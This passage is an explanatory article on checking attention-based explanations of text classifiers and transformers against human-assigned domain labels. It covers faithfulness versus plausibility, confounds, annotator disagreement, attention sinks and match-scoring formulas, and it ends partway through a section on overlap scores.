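# Checking attention-based explanations of text classifiers against human-assigned domain labels

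## Attention weights, domain labels and the claim that connects them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed set. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are systems that sort news articles by subject or film reviews by whether the reviewer liked the film. Many are neural networks, which turn words into vectors (lists of numbers) and pass the vectors through layers of arithmetic. Anyone can check the output against the right answer, but how the network produced it is harder to follow, because the calculation uses millions of numbers set by training rather than by hand.

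Many neural text classifiers use attention, and researchers often start there when they try to explain how a classifier works. Attention gives each part of the input a weight that sets how much it counts in an average. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Researchers may take a heavy weight on a word as a sign that the word mattered. If the heavily weighted words also belong to a recognisable subject, such as medicine or law, they may go on to claim that the classifier works by recognising that subject. Whether the match supports this claim depends on how the weights arise and what the domain labels are.

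### From words to a prediction

Attention of this kind began in machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) built a network that computed a new set of weights over the source sentence for each word of the translation. A classifier produces a single label, so it needs only one set of weights per text. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) adapted attention to classification. The formulas below follow theirs, simplified to a text of one sentence.

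A classifier might have to assign the sentence "Zebra stripes provide camouflage" to one of two subjects, Science & Mathematics or Computers & Internet. It first gives the word at each position $t$ a vector $h_t$. In Yang and colleagues' design, these vectors come from a recurrent network that processes the sentence in both directions and carries information from word to word, so the vector for "stripes" also contains some information about "zebra" and "camouflage".

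Next comes a score for each word:

$$u_t = \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad e_t = u_t^{\top} u_w$$

Training sets the matrix $W$, the vector $b$ and the "context vector" $u_w$. The tanh function maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, and the score $e_t$ is high when the result points the same way as $u_w$. Yang and colleagues compare $u_w$ to a fixed query for informative words. The name "additive attention" fits the general form, which adds a term for the word to a term for a query $Q$. Jain and Wallace (2019) write this form as $v^{\top}\tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)$ in *Attention is not Explanation*. When the query never changes, its term is constant and can be included in $b$.

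The softmax function then turns the scores into weights, the weights give an average of the word vectors, and an output layer turns that average into a probability for each label:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad s = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c s + b_c)$$

Some invented numbers make this concrete. The vectors here have two entries each, where Yang and colleagues used a hundred.

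| Word | Score $e_t$ | $\exp(e_t)$ | Weight $\alpha_t$ | Vector $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 | 7.39 | 0.40 | (3, 0) |
| stripes | 1 | 2.72 | 0.15 | (1, 1) |
| provide | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | (0, 1) |
| camouflage | 2 | 7.39 | 0.40 | (3, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 18.50, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The weighted average of the four vectors is roughly (2.5, 0.2). In this toy example, the output layer takes the first entry as the score for Science & Mathematics and the second as the score for Computers & Internet. A final softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09. With equal weights of 0.25, the average would have been (1.75, 0.5) and the first probability 0.78, so attention makes the classifier more confident here without changing its answer.

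Training compares the predicted probabilities with the correct label and adjusts every parameter, including $u_w$, to make that label more probable. The attention weights are a by-product of this process, which includes no instruction about which words should receive weight. A weight determines how much a word's vector counts, while the vector and the output layer together determine which label it favours. For example, a word with the vector (0, 3) and a weight of 0.40 would have pulled the prediction towards Computers & Internet. In this design, the same set of weights serves every label because the network computes it before the output layer compares the labels.

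### Weights on sentences and on heads

The same arithmetic works on any list of vectors, so it can weight things other than words. The full network of Yang and colleagues applies it twice. It averages word vectors into a vector for each sentence, then scores the sentences and averages their vectors into one for the document. Each word has a weight within its sentence and each sentence has a weight within the document, so a word with a high weight may count for little if its sentence has a negligible one.

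*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) uses attention over sentences to predict which statutes apply to a legal case. The model computes attention separately for each statute, using a query derived from the statute's text instead of a fixed query. A sentence about falsified minutes can therefore get a high weight for a section on forgery and a low weight for a section on rioting. The explanation for a predicted statute consists of the sentences with the highest weights for that statute.

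Weights can also fall on attention heads. A head is one of several attention computations that run side by side, each with its own parameters and its own weights. In the news classifier of Liu, Greene and Dong (2022), in *A Novel Perspective to Look At Attention*, every head takes its own weighted average of the words in an article, and a second attention layer then puts weights on the heads:

$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k h_k$$

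Here $h_k$ is the average from head $k$, $\beta_k$ is the weight on that head, and $d$ is the vector passed to the output layer. Liu and colleagues used 180 heads for one news collection and 30 for another, and they treat each head as a topic. A claim about "the attention" of this model could refer to the words with the most weight within a head or the heads with the most weight for an article, and what is true of one may not be true of the other.

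### Transformers

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, multiplies the choices. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built it from this operation:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The head derives three vectors from each token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) To score a pair of tokens, the head takes the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, then divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension $d_k$ to keep the scores moderate. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which the head uses to average the values. Each token has its own query and therefore its own set of weights over the text.

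Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, released a transformer that became a common starting point for text classifiers. Its smaller version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its larger version has 24 layers with 16 heads each. For a text of 100 tokens, each head produces 100 sets of 100 weights, so the smaller version's 144 heads produce 1.44 million weights. Large language models, which are now also used to classify text, have even more heads. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted models with between 512 and 1,200 heads to tasks such as sorting news and detecting phishing links.

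To classify a text, BERT puts a special marker in front of it and passes the marker's final vector to an output layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast models, describes the same route from the marker to the label probabilities. The marker's weights in the last layer are the closest equivalent to the single set of weights in the zebra example, but the match is loose. By that stage eleven layers have already mixed the tokens, so the vector at the position of "camouflage" may hold information from anywhere in the text. Each layer also adds its attention output to the incoming vectors and sends the sum through a further network, one position at a time, and the weights reflect neither operation. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) describes an attention weight as governing how important a token is for the next representation of another token. That is importance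 for an intermediate step, and many such steps lie between it and the label.

Anyone who reports what a transformer attends to must pick a layer, a head and a position, or average over them. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) used only a recurrent network because, after preliminary experiments on BERT-like models, they had little hope of finding one layer or head whose weights people would accept as an explanation.

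### Domain labels, plausibility and faithfulness

A domain label is a category, such as "medicine" or "law", that people have assigned to a document, a passage or a word. Yang and colleagues tested their network on the Yahoo Answers collection, which sorts questions into ten such categories. A question about why zebras have stripes, for example, has the label Science & Mathematics. Yang and colleagues also trained the network on these labels, so the labels are not independent of it. The label applies to the whole question, so someone has to decide which of its words are scientific before comparing the label with weights on words.

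*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of two properties of explanations that matter here. The first, plausibility, is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in practice means how well it agrees with what people would mark as relevant. In one dataset that Nguyen and colleagues use, people highlighted the words in restaurant reviews that justified the label, so attention on those words is plausible.

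Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. For example, a classifier might sort court cases by area of law using only the judge's name in the heading, because each judge in the training data heard one type of case. An explanation that highlights the name would be faithful, though a lawyer would find it absurd. If it highlighted the disputed contract terms instead, the lawyer would be satisfied but would have the wrong idea of how the classifier works.

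Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting would help users, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but it would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached that answer. They worry about people confusing the two properties in court, where a judge might mistake a plausible explanation of a predicted reoffence for the model's real reasoning. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) gives a similar warning about legal classifiers, that an unfaithful explanation can suggest principled reasoning while hiding biased or arbitrary patterns.

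Faithfulness is also harder to measure. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. One common proxy deletes the highlighted words and records whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, but they insist that human-provided labels should not be used to evaluate it, because such labels reflect what people expect the model to do. Domain labels are also provided by people, so their agreement with attention bears first on plausibility, and treating it as evidence of faithfulness requires further argument.

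### The inference

Yang and colleagues give a clear example of this argument. They report that the heavy weights fall on "zebra", "camouflage" and "predator" in the zebra question, and on "web" and "browsers" in a question labelled Computers & Internet. More generally, they present attention as insight into "which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". Oikarinen and colleagues similarly infer that one head of a language model specialises in phishing, partly because its weights fall only on the "Phishing" tokens when the model processes web addresses and show no clear pattern on other tasks. *Head Pursuit* (2025) also reports that heads in text-generating models often specialise in narrow semantic areas, although its method uses the models' internal vectors rather than attention weights.

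Spelled out, the inference has three steps:

1. The attention weights agree with the domain labels.
2. So the model has picked out the domain.
3. So the domain explains the model's decisions.

Any of the three can be wrong independently of the others, but authors seldom state them all, and a reader can go from the first to the third without noticing the second.

Step 1 can fail even when the examples look good. A few documents with well-placed weights may be the best of thousands, and a head may be labeled "law" only because someone searched its top words for a subject.

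Step 2 can fail even when the agreement is real. Suppose that a head puts heavy weight on rare words, whatever they mean. It will give heavy weight to "tort" in a legal text and "stent" in a medical one, so its weights will agree rather well with labels for specialist vocabulary. But the weights would depend on rarity, and the head would give heavy weight to surnames in a collection where those were the rare words.

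Step 3 can fail even when a head singles out a domain. A spam filter might contain a head that responds only to medical vocabulary, while the output layer gives that head almost no influence on the verdict. A subtler problem appears in the zebra sentence, where "Zebra" and "camouflage" have the same vector. Moving nearly all of the weight on "camouflage" to "Zebra" therefore changes neither the average nor the probability of 0.91, but a reader of the new weights would name one decisive word instead of two. Researchers disagree about how often trained classifiers behave like this and what it means for attention as an explanation.

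The conclusion can also be true when the first step is false. A recurrent network or a transformer can carry information about a text's subject into the vector for "provide" or for a full stop. The attention weights may then be high on tokens that no one would assign to any domain, even though every decision the classifier makes depends on the domain.

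## Published matches and how external their labels were

A match between attention weights and domain labels is weak evidence if nothing could have prevented it. A classifier that learns to separate sport from business will usually come to put weight on words such as "goalkeeper" and "dividend", because doing so lowers its training error. Finding the weight there afterwards mostly confirms that the training worked. A stronger test needs external labels, which come from outside the process that produced the weights and their interpretation. A domain label is external if it meets three conditions:

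1. Nobody trained the classifier to predict it.
2. Nobody used it to fit the attention weights, or to select the head, layer or interpretation that a study reports.
3. The people who assigned it had not seen the attention weights.

Selection matters because one of the 144 heads in the smaller BERT may match a list of legal terms by chance, and anyone who checks every head against the list will find it. Seeing the weights can also change the labels, since an annotator who sees "plaintiff" highlighted may be quicker to label a passage legal.

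External labels can still mislead. For example, a library's subject headings would be external to a classifier trained on a newspaper's section names, but a match with the headings adds little if the headings and sections sort the articles almost identically. The conditions also don't rule out confounds, which are other properties, such as publisher or length, that correlate with both the weights and the labels.

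### Topics that researchers named after training

Liu and colleagues trained a news classifier in which each head stands for a topic. They used articles from Microsoft's news site, sorted into 15 categories, and short items from HuffPost, sorted into 26. They chose the number of heads for each collection by comparing classification performance on validation data. After training, they computed each head's weights over the whole vocabulary, took the 25 highest-weighted words as the head's topic, and named some of the topics by hand.

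Liu and colleagues score these topics by coherence, which is high when the words in a list tend to occur together in text. Coherence averaged 0.58 for the Microsoft articles and 0.56 for the HuffPost items. They write that topics between 0.55 and 0.8 usually have precise meanings, so the average head is only just inside that range. Their labels did not always match the scores. They labelled one list "Unknown" although it scored 0.61, because it mixes words like "serveware", "depositors" and "horseshoes". A list about times and events scored only 0.38, but they could read it easily and named it "Schedule". They labelled four of the sixteen lists they print "Unknown". The list they call "Diseases" includes measles, mumps and listeria, but also "soundproofed", "stepfamilies" and the surnames of a basketball player and an actor.

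None of this compares the heads with the news categories. Coherence uses no domain labels, and people chose the names while looking at the heads' top words. The news categories would not have been external labels either, because the model was trained to predict them.

Liu and colleagues compared their classifier with six others, including BERT, but only on how well they classify. They give no coherence score for an ordinary topic model, randomly drawn words or untrained heads, so it is hard to know whether 0.58 is high. The accuracy results also raise a doubt about what the topics contribute, because the most accurate version had topics that were much harder to interpret. That version used word vectors from DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and reached 82.8% on the Microsoft articles, against 79.8% for the version with simpler word vectors.

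A similar design for restaurant reviews has less evidence behind it. In *Aspect Category Detection via Topic-Attention Network*, Movahedi, Ghadery and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect which categories, such as food, price or service, a review sentence mentions. Each "topic" $i$ in the network has a trained vector $T_i$, and each word's score for that topic is $h_t^{\top} T_i$, the dot product of the word's vector $h_t$ and $T_i$. A softmax over these scores gives every topic its own set of weights on the sentence. To interpret the topics, Movahedi and colleagues displayed the weights for two sentences. In one, a topic put all its weight on "service", and they suggest that it may model the category for general service. In the other, they link topic 1 both to drinks and to a category for anecdotes and miscellaneous remarks. This is probably a slip, but they report no count over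 the test sentences that would show what topic 1 responds to.

The categories were again the training target. Training also included a penalty that pushed the topic vectors apart, so some division of the words among topics was built in. The topics alone did not clearly improve performance. On the harder of two datasets, the full network reached an F1 score of 78.4%, compared with 75.3% for an ordinary network with a single set of attention weights. (F1 combines the share of detected categories that are correct with the share of correct categories that the network detects.) When Movahedi and colleagues kept the topics but removed an unusual output function, the full network's score fell to 74.8%.

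### Weights pooled over a corpus

Two sentences can be chosen to suit almost any reading. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, reduced this problem by adding up attention over a whole collection. For a word $w$ and a category $l$, they computed

$$I(w,l) = \frac{1}{f(w)+\gamma}\sum_{d \in C_l}\;\sum_{t:\,w_t = w} \alpha_t^{d}$$

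where $C_l$ contains the training documents that the classifier assigns to $l$, $\alpha_t^d$ is the attention weight at position $t$ of document $d$, and $f(w)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the training collection. Dividing by $f(w)$ keeps commas and words like "the" from collecting a high total through sheer frequency. The constant $\gamma$ holds back rare words. With $\gamma = 1{,}000$, a word that occurs 4,000 times and collects a total weight of 500 scores 0.1, while a word that occurs ten times and collects a weight of 5 scores only 0.005.

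Shi and colleagues applied this to 50,000 news articles in five categories taken from the articles' web addresses. The top words for sports included "quarterback", "coach" and "basketball", but the top four for business were "inc", "corp", "boston" and "massachusetts", and "cambridge" and "somerville" also made the top twenty. When Shi and colleagues checked the data, they found that many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*, so the classifier had learned to use words associated with the publisher.

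A few well-chosen heat maps could easily have hidden this useful result, which also shows how a confound can be mistaken for a domain. Shi and colleagues' model groups its keywords into ten "concepts", and for business articles one of these contains "boston", "massachusetts", "cambridge", "washington" and "detroit". They accurately describe it as locations, but a reader who saw only that description might conclude that the classifier uses a company's location, when part of the weight reflects which newspaper printed the story.

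Pooling does not make the labels external, because the five categories were the training target and the formula sorts documents by the category that the classifier predicts. Shi and colleagues also adjusted the model to obtain meaningful concepts. They penalised overlap between concepts, and they randomly dropped some of the concept weights during training because otherwise one concept took most of the weight and the keywords were no longer coherent. These design choices are reasonable, but they mean that the concepts are readable partly as a result of selection.

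To test whether the keywords matter to the predictions, they built a much simpler classifier from the pooled scores, using only the five words with the most attention in each article. It agreed with the original model on about 84% of the news articles, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common categories. The attended words therefore carry information about the category. This doesn't show that the original model relied on them, because words typical of business would help a simple classifier recognise business articles whether or not the original model used those words. The original model was also right about 92% of the time, so any reasonably accurate classifier would often agree with it.

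### Labels that the models did not learn from

He and colleagues (2017) took domain labels out of the training altogether. Their model is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, and Alekseev, Tutubalina and colleagues (2020), in *Improving unsupervised neural aspect extraction for online discussions using out-of-domain classification*, explain how it works. It first averages the word vectors $w_i$ of a sentence into a vector $y$, then scores each word by how well it fits that average, using $w_i^{\top} A\, y$ with a trained matrix $A$. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted average of the word vectors is $z$. The next step tries to rebuild $z$ as a mixture of a fixed number of aspect vectors, the rows of a matrix $T$:

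$$r = T^{\top}\,\mathrm{softmax}(W z + b)$$

Training adjusts $A$, $T$, $W$ and $b$ to bring $r$ close to $z$. An aspect is a direction useful for summarising sentences, and its nearest words might be "steak", "fish" and "stew". The aspect vectors start from the centres of clusters of similar words, so they are partly organised by topic before the attention is trained.

The model is trained without any food or service labels. The restaurant sentences used for scoring came with labels that other researchers had published in 2009, so the annotators cannot have seen the model's weights. The weak point is the matching of the model's unnamed aspects to those labels. Tulkens and van Cranenburgh (2020) note in *Embarrassingly Simple Unsupervised Aspect Extraction* that He and colleagues did this by hand. Someone who knew the list of labels therefore decided what each aspect meant before scoring,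 and that choice alone can raise the score.

Tulkens and van Cranenburgh report an average F1 of 79.6 on these sentences for the model of He and colleagues. They also tried a method without attention, which averages the word vectors of a sentence and picks whichever of the words "food", "staff" and "ambience" has the closest vector. It scored 77.2. The two methods differ in more than attention, since only the model of He and colleagues needs the hand mapping. Tulkens and van Cranenburgh's own system allows a cleaner comparison because the rule for picking the label stays fixed. Ordinary attention raised its score from 77.2 to 80.6, and a variant that weights words by their closeness to the 200 most frequent nouns in restaurant reviews raised it to 86.4. So attention helped to find the domain, though word vectors alone produced much of the match. About 60% of the sentences are labelled as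 food, which also makes the task easier.

The labels are nearly external for that system because nobody mapped aspects by hand, and Tulkens and van Cranenburgh tuned its settings on other restaurant collections. But its attention comes from a fixed formula over word vectors, so the result is weak evidence about the weights a trained classifier would learn.

The match also depends on the kind of text. Alekseev and colleagues found that the model of He and colleagues produced less coherent aspects from newsgroup posts than from reviews. For an electronics newsgroup, some aspects grouped words about wiring and others grouped fragments of e-mail addresses. They suggest this may be because reviewers stay on their subject while people in discussions wander. They improved the aspects by training a separate classifier to recognise sentences typical of the newsgroup and discarding the rest. But this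 filter uses the newsgroup label to select the text on which the attention is fitted, so the label would no longer be an external check on whether the aspects match the newsgroup's subject.

*Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification* (2016) comes closest to checking a trained classifier's attention against fully external labels. Pappas and Popescu-Belis trained a model with attention over sentences on 50,000 audiobook reviews to predict reviewers' ratings of aspects such as the story and the performance. They asked at least four paid annotators how much each of the 1,662 sentences in 100 other reviews explained each of three ratings. The model did not learn from these answers, and the annotators judged the sentences rather than the attention weights.

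The weights predicted the human answers better than chance for all three aspects, and best for performance, which was the least ambiguous. They also compared well with a model trained directly on human answers. But the annotators labeled sentences by their relevance to a rating rather than their domain. Pappas and Popescu-Belis draw this distinction themselves, noting that a sentence that only reports a fact about the story belongs to that subject but has no relevance to the rating. They list topic labels as a possible extension.

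Sen and colleagues (2020) collected similar judgements for single words in Yelp-Hat, which contains the 3,482 highlighted restaurant reviews that Nguyen and colleagues use. These highlights are external to a classifier trained only on the labels of whole reviews, but they too mark evidence for a verdict. Someone who highlights "disgusting" has marked an opinion that could as easily appear in a hotel review.

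### Attention trained on human marks

Once people have marked words, a researcher can train attention to reproduce the marks. Nguyen and colleagues did this by adding a term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_a$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures classification errors, $\mathcal{L}_a$ measures the mismatch between the attention scores and the human marks, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts. Raising $\lambda$ improved the match on restaurant reviews, hate speech and pairs of sentences. Classification got worse only on the sentence pairs, where annotators had unusual instructions and often left words the two sentences shared unmarked.

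When the training objective rewards attention for matching human marks, the match is not evidence that attention finds the relevant words unaided. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the human marks with a rule that gives weight mainly to nouns, verbs and adjectives, in proportion to how often annotators had marked each word. They trained attention to follow the rule, then compared it with the human marks. Its plausibility scores settled at about 0.65 on restaurant reviews and 0.52 on hate speech, the same as the rule's own scores, because attention had learned to copy the rule.

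Agreement on texts outside the training set is more informative because it shows that the network can mark new reviews roughly as an annotator would. It still does not show that the classification depends on the marked words, because the vectors for those words can carry information from the rest of the text.

Agreement on a new task goes further. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), Mihaila trained a small network called ExpNet to predict which words people would mark from the attention weights of BERT. For each word it receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer. They are the weights that each of the 12 heads puts on the word from the position of the classification marker, and the weights in the opposite direction. BERT itself stays unchanged. Mihaila trained ExpNet on marked words from two tasks and tested it on a third, rotating through film reviews, grammatical errors and hate speech. The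 scores are F1 for the marked words:

| Method | Film reviews | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of twelve other explanation methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Average attention in the last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet ranks first on all three tasks, even though its training data included no marks from the task being tested. When Mihaila gave the network BERT's internal word vectors instead of attention weights, it did worse on every task. Attention weights therefore contain some information about what people will mark, in a form similar enough across tasks for a small network to use.

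In the grammar column, random marking beats all twelve methods other than ExpNet. Those twelve had to mark fifteen words per sentence, so they often marked nearly everything. ExpNet could choose how many words to mark, which may explain part of its lead.

ExpNet might also transfer between tasks without recognizing subject matter. Nguyen and colleagues report that nouns, verbs and adjectives make up more than half of the words people marked in restaurant reviews and hate speech. If attention patterns in BERT distinguish such words from "the" and "of", ExpNet could learn to prefer them on any task. Mihaila's comparisons do not include a rule that marks words by part of speech, so the size of this effect is unknown.

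### When annotators disagree

All of these scores treat the human marks as the right answer, but people mark different words. Suppose two annotators each mark three words in a sentence and have two in common. The F1 of one against the other is $2 \times 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67$. Attention that reproduced the first annotator's marks would also score 0.67 against the second, and the shortfall would come entirely from the annotators' disagreement.

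Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report alpha for two hate speech collections in *Disagreeing Rationales*. For 20,000 English posts with three annotators each, alpha was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the marked words. Agreement was higher between two experts who labelled 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, with an alpha of 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the marked words.

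The usual remedy is to keep the words that a majority marked. A majority is more consistent than any one annotator, so a model can agree with it better than individual people do. This may partly explain why Pappas and Popescu-Belis found that their model's weights were about as reliable as a qualified annotator for one aspect of the audiobook reviews and more reliable for another. For the same reason, a model's match score can exceed the agreement between two people.

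How researchers combine annotators' marks affects the result. Muscato and colleagues trained attention on several versions of the same annotations. For the Portuguese comments, training on the majority's marks gave an F1 of 0.745 for the marked words, while training on every word that any annotator had marked gave 0.556. For the English posts, graded marks, which record how many annotators chose each word, gave the best ranking of words. They scored 0.798 against 0.753 for majority marks, where 1 is perfect, but this modest advantage could be partly luck because the experiment used a single random seed.

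Leaving out difficult labels also improves a match. Tulkens and van Cranenburgh scored only food, staff and ambience, partly because earlier work had found the annotations for price and anecdotes unreliable. They also dropped every sentence that did not express exactly one of the three. This is sensible for comparing systems, but the score applies only to sentences whose subject is fairly obvious.

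### Labels from language models

Marking words by hand is slow, so language models now do some of it. Mihaila used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to mark the training texts for film reviews and grammar. In preliminary checks, its marks reached an F1 of 0.66 for film reviews and 0.88 for grammar. A later, more capable model would probably do better, but accuracy is only part of the problem.

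A language model can label texts without seeing the attention weights, so its labels can meet the formal conditions for being external. They may still be less independent than a person's, because the language model and the classifier have often learned from similar text. If both associate "boston" with business, they can agree even though the word has little to do with business. A single pass by one model also hides disagreement, because there is no second set of labels to compare.

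Mihaila's account is inconsistent about who produced the test labels. According to the main text, two people annotated the film and grammar test sets independently. According to the appendix, two people verified marks that the language model had already made for part of those sets. If the appendix is right, ExpNet's scores on these tasks partly measure agreement with a language model, and the people who checked the marks may have been inclined to accept them.

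The hate speech result is safer because human annotators marked those posts for an earlier project. But Mihaila had already used human marks from that collection to choose the language model and refine its instructions. That model then marked all the texts used to train ExpNet for the hate speech test.

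## Scoring the match between attention and labels

A match score measures how well attention weights agree with domain labels. The choice of score depends first on whether people labelled words or whole documents. If they labelled words, a score can compare weights within a text and show whether medical words get more attention than the rest. If they labelled documents, no individual word is marked as medical, so the score has to compare texts, for example a head's weight in medical documents with its weight in legal ones. The two kinds of score can give different results, for example when a head attends to drug names wherever they occur but the model gives that head the same weight in every document.

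### Words: the attention ratio

A word-level score needs one weight per word. Additive attention supplies this, but each transformer head produces a full set of weights from every position. Muscato and colleagues reduce these to one set in two ways, by taking only the weights from the position of the classification marker or by averaging the weights from all positions. Transformers also split long words into several tokens. *Logion* (2023), which applies BERT to Greek philology, adds up the attention a word's tokens receive and averages the attention they send out, so the weights from each word still sum to 1.

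The simplest score is the share of attention that falls on labelled tokens, divided by their share of the text:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{t \in L} \alpha_t}{|L|/n}$$

Here $L$ is the set of labelled tokens and $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. Perfectly even attention would give a ratio of 1. If 12 of a text's 100 tokens are labelled medical and together receive 0.30 of the attention, the ratio is 0.30/0.12 = 2.5.

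The medical terms' share of attention and their share of the text must be measured in the same units. Suppose a sentence has ten words, and the model splits its two medical terms into four tokens each and leaves the other words whole. The sentence then has 16 tokens, and a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the eight medical tokens half of the total. Dividing that half by the medical share of the words, 0.2, gives 2.5, even though the head attends no more to medical tokens than to others.

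Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison in *BERTology Meets Biology* for transformers trained on protein sequences, where the tokens are amino acids. They counted each attention weight above 0.3 once instead of adding up all the weights, and left out heads with fewer than 100 such weights. One head directed 64% of this strong attention to positions that are chemically modified after the cell has built the protein. Only 0.8% of positions have that label, so the ratio is 80. The same head directed 49% of its strong attention to binding sites, which make up 4.8% of positions. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so some positions presumably have both labels, and it is hard to tell which property the head's attention depends on.

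Ratios for different labels are not directly comparable, because the highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the label's share of the text. This maximum is 125 for the modified positions and about 8.3 for the medical tokens. The average over texts also depends on whether the ratios are computed before or after pooling. If one medical token in 100 gets 0.10 of the attention in one text, and 50 in 100 get 0.50 in another, the two ratios are 10 and 1, and their mean is 5.5. Pooling the texts first gives 0.30/0.255, or about 1.2.

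### Attention sinks

The ratio changes a good deal if one of the 100 tokens is a special marker that takes 0.40 of the attention. The other tokens then share the remaining 0.60, and the medical ones have half of it. They are also 12 of 99 tokens rather than 12 of 100, so dropping the marker and rescaling gives

$$R' = \frac{0.30/0.60}{12/99} = 4.125$$

or about 4.1, from the same weights that gave 2.5.

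Attention sinks, tokens that collect a large share of attention whatever the text says, are common. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, add that a sink must carry little information, since a word can get a heavy weight for good reason. A widely discussed explanation is that the softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and a token that appears in every text can receive it. *What Does BERT Look At?* describes a head in which direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns attend mostly to the separator, a marker that BERT places at the end of a segment. From the fifth layer on, where attention to the separator becomes heavy, small changes in those weights also make very little difference to BERT's output.

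*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that in BERT models trained for particular tasks, the classification marker in the last layer attends most to the separator on most tasks and to punctuation on three others. This is the most awkward finding for text classifiers, because a researcher would naturally choose these weights as BERT's single set of word weights. *What are you sinking?* (2025) found that attention in both BERT and the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa concentrates on the opening marker in early layers and on the closing marker in later ones.

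Dropping the first token is not always enough. Ermakov (2026), in *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations*, sorted the heads of three language models by the geometric shape of their weights. The shape typical of a sink was the best fit for 67% to 80% of head and passage combinations, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the sink was a token other than the first on a quarter of the passages. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) studied 11 model families and reports additional sinks, mainly in the middle layers, that draw less attention than the main one. Giving the heads a purpose-built sink does not fully solve the problem either. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the first token still received substantial attention in several heads after the developers added one.

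Researchers disagree about what turns a token into a sink. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) moved the start marker further into the text in two language models. The sink moved with it, and they conclude that the sink belongs to the token rather than the position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that a similar swap in three models produced sinks in both positions. The figures from Ruscio and colleagues fit this second result fairly well. In Llama-3.2-1B, the head most attentive to the relocated marker gave it 0.92 of its attention, and the head most attentive to the first position, which the marker had left, gave that position 0.59.

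Ruscio and colleagues also tested whether sinks hold information about a text's topic. They took 64 Wikipedia passages on four topics and trained a simple classifier to guess the topic from the vector at a single position. At the most attended positions in Qwen2.5-3B, where one head put up to 0.99 of its attention, the classifier was right 22% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. At the most informative positions, which were in Mistral-7B and received less than 0.01 of the attention, it was right about 42% of the time. Each token in these models has access only to the tokens before it, so the first token cannot hold information about the rest of the passage, which makes the result less surprising. BERT's markers have access to the whole text, so heavy attention to the classification marker may carry content.

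Su and colleagues count a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all positions exceeds the mean by some large factor, such as 1,000. The attention from each position sums to 1, so in a text of $n$ tokens the mean total is exactly 1 and no token can receive more than $n$. A factor of 1,000 can therefore only identify sinks in texts of more than 1,000 tokens, and BERT accepts at most 512. If every position gave the marker in the worked case 0.40, the marker would receive 40 times the mean.

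Vig and colleagues sensibly excluded both of BERT's markers from their analysis, but anyone who does this should also report how much attention they dropped. A head might put 0.98 of its attention on the marker and 0.01 on the 12 medical tokens. After rescaling, the medical tokens again have half of the remaining attention and the ratio is again 4.1, although the head hardly attends to the words.

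### Words: overlap and ranking

A ratio doesn't show how many of the labelled tokens get attention. Overlap scores do. They take the set $T$ of the $k$ heaviest tokens and compare it with the labelled set $L$. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T \cup L|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|T \cap L|}{|T| + |L|} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}$$

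The last equality means that IoU and F1 always put results in the same order.

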